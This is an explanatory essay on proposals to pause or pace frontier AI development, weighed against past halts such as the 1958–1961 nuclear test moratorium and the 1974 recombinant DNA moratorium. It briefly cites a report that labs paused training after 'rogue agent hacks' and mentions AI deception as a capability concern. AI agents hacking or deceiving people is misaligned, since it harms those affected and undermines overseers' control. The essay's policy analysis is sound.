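# What involuntary halts to research and technology show about pausing AI

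## What an AI pause is and why past interruptions bear on it

An AI pause is a deliberate, temporary stop to some part of AI development for the sake of safety. No government or group of companies has yet carried one out across the whole industry, so claims about its effects are mostly guesses. But other work has been halted, usually against the wishes of the people doing it. Governments have suspended nuclear tests, funders have frozen research on dangerous viruses, a pandemic has emptied laboratories, and power failures have idled chip factories. The record of what happened next is patchy, but it bears on most of what people dispute about AI.

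The idea of a pause reached a wide public in March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology. The letter, which eventually gained more than 31,000 signatures, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No laboratory announced a pause in response. In 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, counted over 50,000 signatures. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of companies building frontier models (the most capable of their day) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which requested the tools needed to slow down but did not call for a slowdown. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue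 agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own training around that time. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to ask the whole industry to slow its progress. By that evening the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

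### What exactly would stop

These people were not all asking for the same thing. At least four proposals are called a pause or something similar.

The 2023 letter proposed a pause only on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and the signatories said they did not want a pause on AI development in general. A regulator would more likely set the limit as an amount of compute, the calculation used to train or run a model, because inspectors can find the hardware that provides it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but wrote in his own name, points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that the best chips come from a few companies and sit in large, power-hungry data centres. However, compute is only a proxy for capability, and the same amount produces a better model every year.

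A stop to research would cover the search for better methods as well as large training runs. Peter Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, lean this way. They want an eventual "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until the field has good reason to be confident that it can resume safely, which they think could take decades. Before that, they want an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means for governments to impose a halt on demand. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 would go beyond a pause and ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

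Other proposals tie a pause to a condition rather than a set time. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a scheme in which the results of tests for dangerous capabilities trigger a stop. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought laboratories should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. OpenAI has promised to pause at the "critical" level of its own risk scale until it can build better controls, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Conditions can also govern the restart. The 2025 call on superintelligence would keep the prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Carlsmith calls stopping "red-lighting" and restarting "green-lighting", and he thinks people who plan only for stopping have skipped much of the hard part.

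Pacing, a term AI developers used in 2026, is the mildest proposal. Amodei says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He proposes three steps: evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic has committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Safety experts cited in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) objected that his plan would still allow dangerous progress. Pacing is not strictly a pause, but slowing down raises the same worries as stopping, in a weaker form.

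### Three fears, and the replies

**Displacement** is the fear that halted work will move to another place, funder or method. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that if only one company stopped, rivals would race ahead (Philstar, 2026). Between countries, the worry is mostly about China. Amodei accepts it as a limit on his own plan, since he thinks democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows.

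If large training runs stop, researchers may also shift their effort to algorithms, which are much harder to monitor. Carlsmith starts from a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years, to catch up with a leader who has stopped. A project with a hundredth of the compute would need 6.6 halvings, or about four and a half years. Research might slow during a pause, which would lengthen those times, or AI might do more of the research and shorten them.

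The usual reply is that a pause has to bind everyone who matters. The 2023 letter called for a pause that included "all key actors" and that outsiders could verify. In June, Anthropic supported a pause on the condition that well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). Rivals might not agree to this, but Carlsmith argues that the incentives are better than people assume. In his made-up example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and eventually 10% if both hold back. If the rival is rushing, the country should rush too, because that lowers the risk from 60% to 50%. If the rival is holding back, the country should also hold back, because rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%. Each country's choice therefore depends heavily on what it expects the other to do, and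 a country that assumes the other will cheat may bring that about. He admits that the argument fails for a government that does not believe in the risk.

Jeffrey Heninger, who has catalogued technologies that societies held back from, argues that the fear of research moving abroad has mostly not come true for other technologies. In his account, when regulation made new nuclear plants uneconomic in the United States, reactor research slowed around the world. He attributes this to most innovation in an industry happening in one or a few cities. Such clusters are hard to build, and one that regulation destroys does not usually re-form in another country. He separates invention from copying, which is far easier once a design exists. He also lists counterexamples, the worst of which is the Soviet Union, which signed a treaty against biological weapons and went on developing them. And he grants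 that AI differs in ways that complicate the comparison, because people can do the research remotely, a finished model can be sent as a file, and the economic prize may be enormous.

Heninger's list includes only technologies that people did hold back from, so it shows that a halt without displacement can happen but gives little evidence of how often. It is also biased toward undercounting such halts, because a technology that nobody built leaves few traces for historians. Displacement seems to depend mainly on whether the capacity to do the work already exists somewhere else. Few countries could have taken over the American reactor industry's research, but several companies, some of them in China, can already train AI models near the frontier. The nuclear case is therefore less reassuring for AI than it first looks.

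**Safety decay** is the loss of safe practice during or after a halt. In factories and laboratories, operators get out of practice, equipment is neglected and managers rush the restart. In the AI debate, the argument is that people learn to make systems safe by working on them, so a pause would also stop the learning. Improve the News, a news digest, puts it bluntly, saying that defences against misuse need hands-on experience. Amodei's reason for dismissing a pause in 2023 is stronger. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, and he compares studying their alignment (whether a system does what its developers intend) to doing human psychology on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two spent on them could greatly reduce the danger.

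Advocates of a pause reply that safety work need not stop. The signatories of the 2023 open letter wanted laboratories to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols. Carlsmith treats alignment research on real systems as the main purpose of buying time, though he notes that sharing its results can leak valuable methods to rivals. Both plans depend on safety work continuing at full strength, with the same staff and budgets, after the work around it stops. That is a guess that can be tested against past halts.

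**Catch-up** is faster progress after a halt than before it. The fear is that chips get cheaper and ideas accumulate while training is stopped, and that developers then use this stored-up potential, the overhang, all at once. If progress returns all the way to its old trend, later capabilities arrive no later than they would have without the pause. The field has spent more time at one level of capability and less at the levels after it. That can still be worthwhile if the level where it spent more time was safe and instructive, which is roughly what Amodei believes about the present one.

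Carlsmith's reply is to avoid a single restart. The regimes he favours reapply the safety conditions at each new level, so there is never a day when everyone may proceed at full speed. Heninger expects a long stop to reduce catch-up, because money and talent would leave for other industries.

### Why a halt nobody chose is useful evidence

A company that pauses by choice may do so because a model misbehaved, money ran short or the next step looked too hard. Any of these could slow its work even without a pause, so if progress then slows, nobody can tell whether the pause or the reason for it was responsible. When a flood or a supplier's cut-off stops the work, the timing has little to do with how the work was going, so what follows is more plausibly an effect of the halt. If the event spares a similar group, researchers can compare the two as a natural experiment. Government bans tend to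 be weaker evidence because they often follow an accident or a scare, when the work may already have been in trouble.

The standard way to analyse a natural experiment is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected group over the same period. If a government closed its laboratories in Northland for part of a year while neighbouring Southland kept its own open, the method would subtract the change in Southland from the change in Northland.

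| Papers published | Year before | Year of closure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northland (closed) | 20 | 18 | −2 |
| Southland (open) | 30 | 36 | +6 |

The closure reduced Northland's output by an estimated 8 papers. Northland published 20 papers before the closure and 18 in the year it happened, while Southland went from 30 to 36. Had Northland also grown by 6 papers, it would have published 26, so the estimated effect is (18 − 20) − (36 − 30) = −8. Northland's drop of 2 papers understates the effect because the whole field was growing, and the gap of 18 papers between the two countries that year overstates it because Northland was smaller to begin with.

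The estimate assumes that both countries would have moved in parallel without the closure, and that the closure did not affect Southland. Displacement violates the second assumption. Suppose 2 of Southland's 36 papers came from Northland researchers who took their projects across the border. Without the closure, Southland would have grown by only 4 papers, so Northland would have reached 24. Northland's loss is then 6 papers, not 8, and the field as a whole lost only 4 because 2 of the 6 were still written in Southland. This problem is hard to avoid because the groups most similar to the halted one, which make the best comparisons, are also the most likely to take over its work.

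Repeating the calculation for later years shows whether Northland catches up. Southland began 10 papers ahead. If the gap returns to 10, Northland has recovered its pace but has not made up the missing papers. To do that, it would have to keep the gap below 10 for a while.

### Where the comparison strains

Unlike accidents, deliberate pauses are negotiated, planned and announced in advance. A developer who knows that a training limit begins in March has a strong reason to start its largest run in February, while a laboratory that loses power overnight has no such chance. But the developer can also use the notice to shut down in an orderly way, keep its safety staff and write the restart procedure. Unplanned halts therefore probably exaggerate how much safety would decline during a pause, and they provide no evidence about how much developers would rush to train models before one.

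Whether a halt is negotiated matters most for displacement, the shift of work to those who haven't stopped. An earthquake can stop one firm while its competitors keep running, so it is a fair model of a pause by a single company or country but a poor model of a treaty. However, a treaty takes years to negotiate, and a government that intends to cheat can use that time to prepare.

Some past halts were moratoria that certain scientists or governments chose and others had to obey. In 1974, for example, a group of biologists called for a stop to some gene-splicing experiments, and many of the colleagues who complied had no part in the decision. Such cases are weaker natural experiments because someone chose the timing, but they look more like an AI pause.

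Four features of a halt matter most for the comparison:

- Who imposed it. People under an outsider's order have more reason to look for a way round it than people who agreed to stop.
- What stayed allowed. The 2023 letter would have left most AI work running, whereas a closed building stops the safety work along with everything else.
- Whether rivals also stopped. If they did not, the halt resembles a pause by one company or one country.
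- Whether the end date was known. An employer can keep a team together for six months. With no date, or with a condition such as scientific consensus, the staff start looking for other jobs.

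## The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

From November 1958 to the end of August 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, the only countries with nuclear weapons when the halt began, exploded none. This is probably the closest past match to the pause people propose for AI, since the main rivals stopped together. But the arrangement was flimsy, with no treaty, no inspectors and promises renewed a few months at a time. The American weapons laboratories did not make the decision, and some of their leaders argued throughout for more testing.

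### How the halt began and ended

The Soviet Union had called for a test ban since the mid-1950s, and at the end of March 1958 it announced that it would stop testing unilaterally. This put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. On 22 August President Eisenhower announced that on 31 October the United States would start negotiating a ban and suspend its own tests for a year, with possible extensions. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to the talks but not to the suspension.

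Both sides then used the advance notice to test. The United States fired a last series in Nevada in September and October. The Soviet Union had not tested since March, but *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), by the former head of testing at Los Alamos, records two very large Soviet explosions on 20 September and more until 3 November. The United States carried out 77 tests in 1958, up from 32 the year before, although many came before the August announcement. An announced limit on AI training could set off the same kind of rush.

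The Geneva talks stalled over how to detect underground explosions, which are hard to tell from earthquakes. By May 1961 the Western governments had lowered their demand from 20 inspections a year to 12. The Soviet Union offered three and wanted a veto in the control body. It regarded inspection as spying, and Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface Nuclear Testing Moves Underground* (2023) says the Soviet Union also feared that inspectors would expose its exaggerated claims about its arsenal. On 30 August the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it carried out the first test on 1 September.

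France did not join the moratorium. It exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and had fired three more by the time the moratorium collapsed. The French were pursuing their own programme rather than taking over work halted elsewhere, so this was not displacement. But when the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, it complained that France, a member of the Western alliance, had been testing while Soviet tests were suspended. In the State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), American intelligence analysts gave more weight to military demands, above all work on defences against missiles, and to the crisis over Berlin. The French tests may have been mostly a pretext, but Moscow would have lacked that excuse if France had joined the halt.

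### What the laboratories did instead

The moratorium stopped only nuclear explosions. Eisenhower said in December 1959 that weapon research and "laboratory-type experiments" would continue, and seven new warhead designs entered the American stockpile during the moratorium. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), who all worked at the Livermore weapons laboratory, give this count in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*.

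Some of the testers moved to related projects in the same organisations. Livermore was promoting Plowshare, a scheme to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosions, which needed much the same devices and instruments as a weapons test. Both laboratories also worked on Vela, a programme for detecting other countries' tests. Some of this work was a cover for preparing weapons tests. In June 1961 an official told a contractor to start work on Livermore's test tunnels and bill it to Vela. By the end of the moratorium, Ogle writes, contractors had built eight or ten Nevada sites that could take a full-scale explosion, under the guise of readiness, Vela or research on weapons effects.

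The Pacific, where the United States had fired its largest bombs, had no such cover, and the test organisation there broke up. The scientific group that had run overseas tests for over ten years disbanded on 31 August 1959. At Eniwetok, the main Pacific site, the army had 1,000 people at the end of 1958 and 20 a year later. Ogle thought that officials let the site go because they expected any future agreement to forbid tests in the atmosphere. The military task force that had commanded the Pacific tests closed on 30 June 1961, two months before the Soviet Union resumed testing.

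Accounts differ on what happened to the testing staff. Miller and colleagues say that the country began to lose skilled people in significant numbers after three years. Ogle, who was there, says most of the old testing hands "had somehow weathered the storm". Thorn and Westervelt (1987), in *Hydronuclear Experiments*, say that much of the testing expertise at Los Alamos had dispersed to other activities in less than a year, but that the laboratory quickly assembled a new team when it needed one. These accounts are mostly consistent if people left testing but stayed at the laboratories. The editors who completed Ogle's book say the laboratories had a crew ready in 1961 by luck, because other projects happened to have kept it busy.

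### The hydronuclear experiments

Some of the work that continued was safety work, which the halt helped to start. A nuclear weapon contains ordinary high explosive, which a crash or fire can set off. Designers call a weapon one-point safe if an accidental detonation at any single point of that explosive produces no significant nuclear yield. The newer American designs of the late 1950s were harder to make one-point safe, and the last tests before the moratorium had given puzzling results.

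With no new tests to prepare, the designers studied those results in more detail. In June 1959 two of them, Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, reported that several weapons in the stockpile, or about to enter it, might not be one-point safe. This cast doubt on the safety of four systems that had become operational in 1958. The military restricted how crews handled the weapons, and manufacturers stopped production in some cases. Miller and colleagues add that one bomb, the B28, was in effect grounded and that bomber missions in Europe were suspended.

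A nuclear test was the usual way to find out whether the weapons were safe, but the moratorium ruled tests out. In August 1959 Los Alamos proposed checking their safety with experiments too small to count as nuclear explosions. Its director, Norris Bradbury, wanted his staff to be sure that the president understood what they were doing. Eisenhower approved, and his officials ruled that the work was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium. Los Alamos carried out 35 of these hydronuclear experiments, starting in January 1960, and Livermore ran a smaller number. The largest released less energy than half a pound of high explosive.

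By April 1960 Los Alamos had answered the most urgent safety questions, but the faults it found were harder to fix. It could make one weapon safe quickly only because it had happened to test a safer version at full power before the halt. In 1966 a bomber crashed near Palomares in Spain, and the explosive in two of its bombs detonated without any nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times more likely without the change. The laboratory could describe a safe design for another weapon, which was about to enter production, but could not check that it would work. That weapon had to wait until well after testing resumed.

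Nobody had settled in 1958 whether such experiments were allowed. The Americans decided for themselves, in secret, that they were, and few people outside Los Alamos knew of the work until Eisenhower's science adviser mentioned it in his memoirs in 1976. The experiments seem well justified, and their tiny yields could not have helped anyone design a new weapon of this type. Still, each government was free to interpret the moratorium in its own favour. When American officials discussed a full test ban in the late 1970s, they argued at length over which small experiments it should permit.

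### The Polaris warhead

Many people remember the W47, the warhead of the Navy's submarine-launched Polaris missile, as the weapon that the moratorium spoiled. Livermore designed it in a hurry. The missile was originally due in service in 1963, but after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the Pentagon wanted the first warheads by October 1960, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*. The submarine George Washington went to sea with sixteen armed missiles that November.

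Livermore had not made the W47 one-point safe before the moratorium, and it could no longer test a new design. Instead, it added a mechanical safety device of a kind already used in other warheads. Corrosion later stopped the device from fully arming in many of the warheads inspectors sampled. Miller and colleagues write that a large fraction of the W47s would have been duds, and that the number was growing as the warheads aged. The laboratory replaced the part of the warhead that needed the device with a version that was safe without one, and certified the change with a nuclear test.

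The moratorium is a large part of the reason the W47 had a mechanical device. If testing had continued, Livermore would probably have found a design that didn't need one. But the device's fault came from ageing, so a nuclear test of a new warhead in 1959 would probably have missed it, and the moratorium did not stop anyone from checking the mechanism on old warheads. The refusal to delay deployment did as much as the moratorium to put the device on the submarines, because under the 1963 schedule Livermore could have tested a better design after the halt ended.

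In May 1962 another submarine fired a Polaris missile over the Pacific, and its warhead exploded as planned. That single success is weak evidence of how many other warheads would have failed, because even if half had been duds, one test would have had a 50 percent chance of working.

The W45, which Livermore developed partly during the halt, gave only half its expected yield in a later test under aged conditions. According to Miller and colleagues, five of the ten new designs that entered service between the end of the moratorium and 1964 developed problems that only further tests could resolve. Three of the eleven designs that joined the stockpile after 1970 and were still in it in 1987 had such problems. The difference suggests that the moratorium contributed to the earlier problems, though the numbers are small and one of the three later cases was a known compromise.

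Robert Thorn, by then deputy director of Los Alamos, told Congress in 1985 that his laboratory had certified some untested weapons out of an "excessive belief" in its theories. Nuclear tests both advanced the technology and checked whether it worked. The moratorium stopped those checks while warhead production continued. A pause on large AI training runs would be different because developers could keep testing their existing models. A closer equivalent would be a developer that stopped evaluating its models but kept releasing them.

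Most of this testimony comes from people who wanted to keep testing. Thorn, Westervelt and Miller all worked at the laboratories, and they wrote while Congress was considering tighter limits. Their accounts are also not independent of each other, since Westervelt helped edit Ogle's book and Thorn's testimony supplies much of its epilogue.

Later experience has gone against their broader claim. Miller and colleagues warned in 1987 that weapons scientists' judgement could deteriorate within three to five years without tests. The United States stopped testing in 1992, and Miller himself reported in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* that it had kept confidence in its weapons since then. This time the government paid for a large programme of inspection and research to replace the tests. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) found that the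 country could keep its stockpile safe and reliable without explosive tests, but noted problems in maintaining the necessary facilities and staff.

### The burst of tests

When the Soviet Union resumed testing, it fired 45 shots in 65 days, according to the foreword to Ogle's history. Fourteen were above a megaton, and one, now usually estimated at about 50 megatons, was the largest explosion ever set off. The count of 45 covers only the shots that American instruments detected, and governments have since published fuller counts.

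| Nuclear tests | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 96 | 47 |
| Soviet Union | 16 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 79 | 0 |
| Britain | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

By the end of 1962, the Soviet Union had made up for the tests it missed during the moratorium, but the United States had not. Soviet tests averaged 25 a year in 1957 and 1958 and 34.5 a year from 1959 to 1962, including two years with none. The American average fell from 54.5 to 26.5 over the same periods, even though the United States conducted more tests in 1962 than in any other year.

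The number of tests measures activity rather than technical progress, so it is harder to tell whether weapons technology also caught up. According to Time's *The Atom Decision to Test*, a panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe studied the Soviet tests and reported that the Soviet Union was clearly catching up with the United States in many areas. The Soviet burst of testing probably drew on designs that had accumulated during the halt. But some of the increase would have happened without a moratorium, because the Berlin crisis gave Moscow a reason to show force, and by 1962 both governments could see that a ban on atmospheric tests might be coming.

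The American response built up slowly. The United States carried out its first underground test on 15 September, two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed. But a month earlier, the official responsible for test preparations had reported that the Nevada site was ready for perhaps four tests that would yield useful measurements. Atmospheric tests in the Pacific did not resume until April 1962. By then the Americans had no working site of their own there for most of the shots, so they used the British site at Christmas Island and let Britain test in Nevada. Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* found that the British government was very reluctant to resume testing and that its soldiers and atomic scientists did not lobby hard for it.

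After testing resumed, the Americans tried twice in June 1962 to launch a warhead from Johnston Island, another Pacific base, and explode it at high altitude. Both attempts failed. On the first, the tracking system failed and the commanders destroyed the missile and its warhead in flight. On the second, the rocket broke up about a minute after launch and debris fell on the island, without serious damage. Although President Kennedy wanted the series over quickly, the team spent about two weeks between the attempts building backup tracking. Extra equipment on the rocket caused the second failure, and Ogle does not link it to skills lost during the halt.

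### Did the Soviet Union prepare in secret?

One accusation against the Soviet Union is that it tested secretly during the moratorium. Edward Teller, the physicist who had directed Livermore, made this claim publicly. A panel that Kennedy appointed in June 1961 concluded that secret tests were feasible but found no evidence that any had taken place. Bradbury did not believe the claim.

The other claim, that the Soviet Union secretly prepared to test while its diplomats were still negotiating, is almost certainly true. Nobody can organise 45 explosions in 65 days without preparing in advance. The intelligence analysts judged that work at the Soviet test sites had been under way "for many months", although they thought the decision to use the sites came only in late July. They called the preparations "contingent", meaning that the Soviet Union was preparing in case it decided to test.

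The United States was also preparing to test, on a smaller scale. In May 1961 the official in charge of test preparations warned that any leak would suggest that the Americans were not negotiating in good faith, so the work went ahead quietly. Reporters who toured the Nevada site in July nevertheless wrote about tunnels for nuclear tests. Neither side had promised not to prepare, and the side that had prepared more gained a lead of several months when the halt ended. Kennedy later wanted any treaty to provide for inspection of preparations as well as tests.

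### The 1963 treaty and the price of readiness

In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where cheating was hardest to detect. France did not sign. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff would support the treaty only with four "Safeguards", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. These included a vigorous programme of underground tests and well-supported laboratories. Another, Safeguard C, openly committed the United States to staying ready to resume the banned kinds of test promptly, as the Soviet Union had done secretly in 1961.

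Support for staying ready to test had already been hard to win during the moratorium. In mid-1959 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, sought $27.5 million for the following year's testing budget and expected to spend $8 million or $9 million of it on maintaining Eniwetok alone. After the treaty the Air Force set aside specially equipped aircraft for measuring explosions, bombers for dropping test weapons and a fleet to collect debris. A dedicated wing in New Mexico held realistic exercises with laboratory staff.

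Support for readiness faded as a return to atmospheric testing came to seem less likely. Even the policy's strongest backers in the Senate turned to other matters, and readiness lost support to programmes with a more immediate use. In 1975 the Air Force withdrew its support and President Ford deleted the word "promptly" from the Safeguard. Ten years later, Ogle's editors wrote that the people with relevant experience had "all but disappeared".

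## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the rules that followed, 1974–1979

The 1974 halt came from scientists, some of whom were leading the work they wanted to stop, whereas governments had agreed to the nuclear test moratorium and the weapons laboratories had to comply. The 1974 halt covered certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by cutting and joining DNA from different organisms. They usually attach the new piece to a carrier, such as a plasmid (a small ring of DNA found in bacteria), and put it into a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides.

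### From a letter to federal rules

The worry began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, suggested to his student Janet Mertz in 1970. She would splice DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterial virus and put the result into bacteria. When Mertz described the plan at a summer course in 1971, it alarmed the biologist Robert Pollack, who telephoned Berg to talk him out of it. Berg dropped the experiment, according to *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's paper for a federal bioethics commission. By 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had a simpler way to splice genes. Scientists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the academy turned to Berg.

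He and ten colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen, replied in July 1974 with an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to carriers that can copy themselves. E. coli, the usual laboratory bacterium, also lives in the human gut, so an altered strain might spread. They asked researchers who wanted to put other animal DNA into bacteria only to weigh their plans carefully. The signatories admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write rules, and they called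 for an international meeting.

Nobody could enforce the letter, and nobody inspected laboratories for compliance. The evidence that scientists complied is that no breach has come to light. Cook-Deegan knew of none, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the halt as "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. This evidence is weaker than an audit, but the description is probably right. Few laboratories had the technique, and academics gain little from experiments they cannot publish. When a laboratory did break the later rules, the press reported it within a year.

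Some Europeans suspected the Americans' motives. In a 1975 interview cited in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025), Charles Weissmann, who directed a molecular biology institute in Zürich, recalled hearing that the Americans were setting up a "closed shop", in which they would probably go on exploring their first results while a moratorium kept everyone else out. There is no sign that the Americans carried on with the deferred experiments. But in November 1974, four months into the halt, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method. Two of their co-authors refused to sign away their claims to the invention, and Berg feared that news of the patent would derail the talks on safety (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

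Those talks took place at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 scientists attended, with a few lawyers and journalists (Greenfieldboyce, 2025, *Scientists to meet 50 years after conference that set limits*). The participants replaced the halt with a rule that most work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*). There were four levels of precaution, ranging from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind airlocks and showering on the way out. A few experiments stayed off limits, including any that copied genes from the most dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins.

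The participants also wanted a biological barrier, using bacteria and carriers altered so that they could barely multiply outside the laboratory. They thought this could make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude", and they counted the realisation that such organisms were possible among the meeting's main achievements. Like the hydronuclear experiments at Los Alamos, this was safety work that a halt helped along.

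The Asilomar statement was only a guide for individual scientists until their countries wrote rules. In the United States, the new NIH committee met on the day the conference ended and adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research. The full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and required the NIH's director to certify each carrier before anyone could use it. Privately funded researchers had no duty to follow the guidelines, which critics raised at an NIH hearing. Over the next few years, sixteen bills to regulate the research were introduced in Congress, but none passed.

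For some experiments, the rules were stricter than the moratorium had been. In 1974, scientists who wanted to put a human gene into bacteria only had to think carefully about it first. After Asilomar, they needed weakened bacteria and a moderate-risk laboratory. From June 1976, they needed a P4 laboratory, which in practice meant a military one built for germ warfare research. This may be why accounts disagree about how long the moratorium lasted. The voluntary deferral lasted seven months, but Stern counts two years, up to the NIH guidelines, in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (1995).

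In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), voted for its own moratorium on work that needed P3 or P4 containment, regardless of who funded it. The council rescinded it early in 1977 after a rancorous debate. Compliance with the moratorium is weak evidence that researchers would obey such a halt, because Harvard had not yet finished its P3 laboratory.

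The NIH enforced its rules on scientists through its funding. In 1977 an environmental group discovered that the agency had no signed agreement covering the work of Charles Thomas, a Harvard Medical School researcher who had called the dangers of recombinant DNA "imaginary". The NIH froze his grants for this work for five months, until investigators concluded that he had followed the safety rules all along. Decades later, American officials also withheld funding to halt some research on dangerous viruses.

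### The race to make insulin

A race between three groups to make human insulin in bacteria put these rules under strain. People with diabetes relied on insulin from animals, and bacteria carrying the human gene might make it cheaply. Walter Gilbert led one group at Harvard, William Rutter and Howard Goodman led another at UCSF, and the third was Genentech, which Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson had founded in April 1976. The winner could expect drug company contracts and perhaps a Nobel Prize, and *A Scientific Race* (The Harvard Crimson, 1978) reported worries that researchers were taking shortcuts.

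The two university groups started from living tissue. Cells in the pancreas copy the insulin gene into RNA, a molecule related to DNA. The researchers extracted this RNA, converted it back into DNA, spliced the DNA into a plasmid and put the plasmid into bacteria. They began with rats because rat genes did not require a P4 laboratory.

Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a young German researcher at UCSF, used a plasmid called pBR322 before it was cleared for use. The NIH's committee had approved it in mid-January, but the rules also required the director to certify it, and he had not yet done so. Ullrich had been in the country for six months and had heard of the approval second-hand, through a phone call to another laboratory. His colleague Peter Seeburg made the same mistake while working with the rat gene for growth hormone.

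The laboratory learned on 4 February that the plasmid was uncertified. According to Yi, the team kept working with the bacteria until early March, long enough to show that one colony contained the insulin gene. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after Rutter had spoken to the NIH's deputy director. He then repeated the experiment with another plasmid, which the NIH certified on 18 April. On 23 May Rutter and Goodman announced the first cloning of a mammalian gene without mentioning the breach.

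*Science* exposed the breach on 30 September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists in the field had begun to question how the group had worked so fast when a Harvard team was taking considerably longer over similar experiments. The Senate held hearings, but the university and the NIH took no further action. Yi also reports a later suspicion about the published version of the experiment, which the group had finished only three weeks after the second plasmid was certified. Twenty years later, the parties to a patent case were still disputing what the laboratory had done after learning of the breach.

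Whether this counts as safety decay is debatable. Nobody was hurt. The NIH certified pBR322 in July, and it turned out to be safer than the plasmid Ullrich used when he repeated the work to comply with the rules. The NIH office for the guidelines admitted to being "desperately understaffed". But an observer who spent 95 days in Boyer's laboratory, which had made pBR322, wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The original mistake looks like poor administration, but carrying on for a month after discovering it looks more like haste.

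Gilbert's group lost time by following the rules. While Harvard finished its P3 laboratory, the group borrowed MIT's for about a year, and by the summer of 1978 its bacteria were making rat insulin. To work with the human gene, it needed a P4 laboratory. Gilbert secured a month at Porton Down, a military research centre in England, through his connections with the new company Biogen. In an interview for the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he describes a laboratory that its staff could sterilise completely if an alarm went off. The team tried to isolate the human gene but got the rat gene instead. Gilbert and his colleagues blamed dry rat DNA stuck to a glass tube or gel plate, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978).

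The newspaper attributed the trip to "less stringent regulations" in Britain, which seems at best half right. British officials judged experiments case by case, which gave them more flexibility, but their standards for physical containment were stricter than the American ones. Gilbert needed a building that met the P4 standard, and moving the experiment abroad made it more secure.

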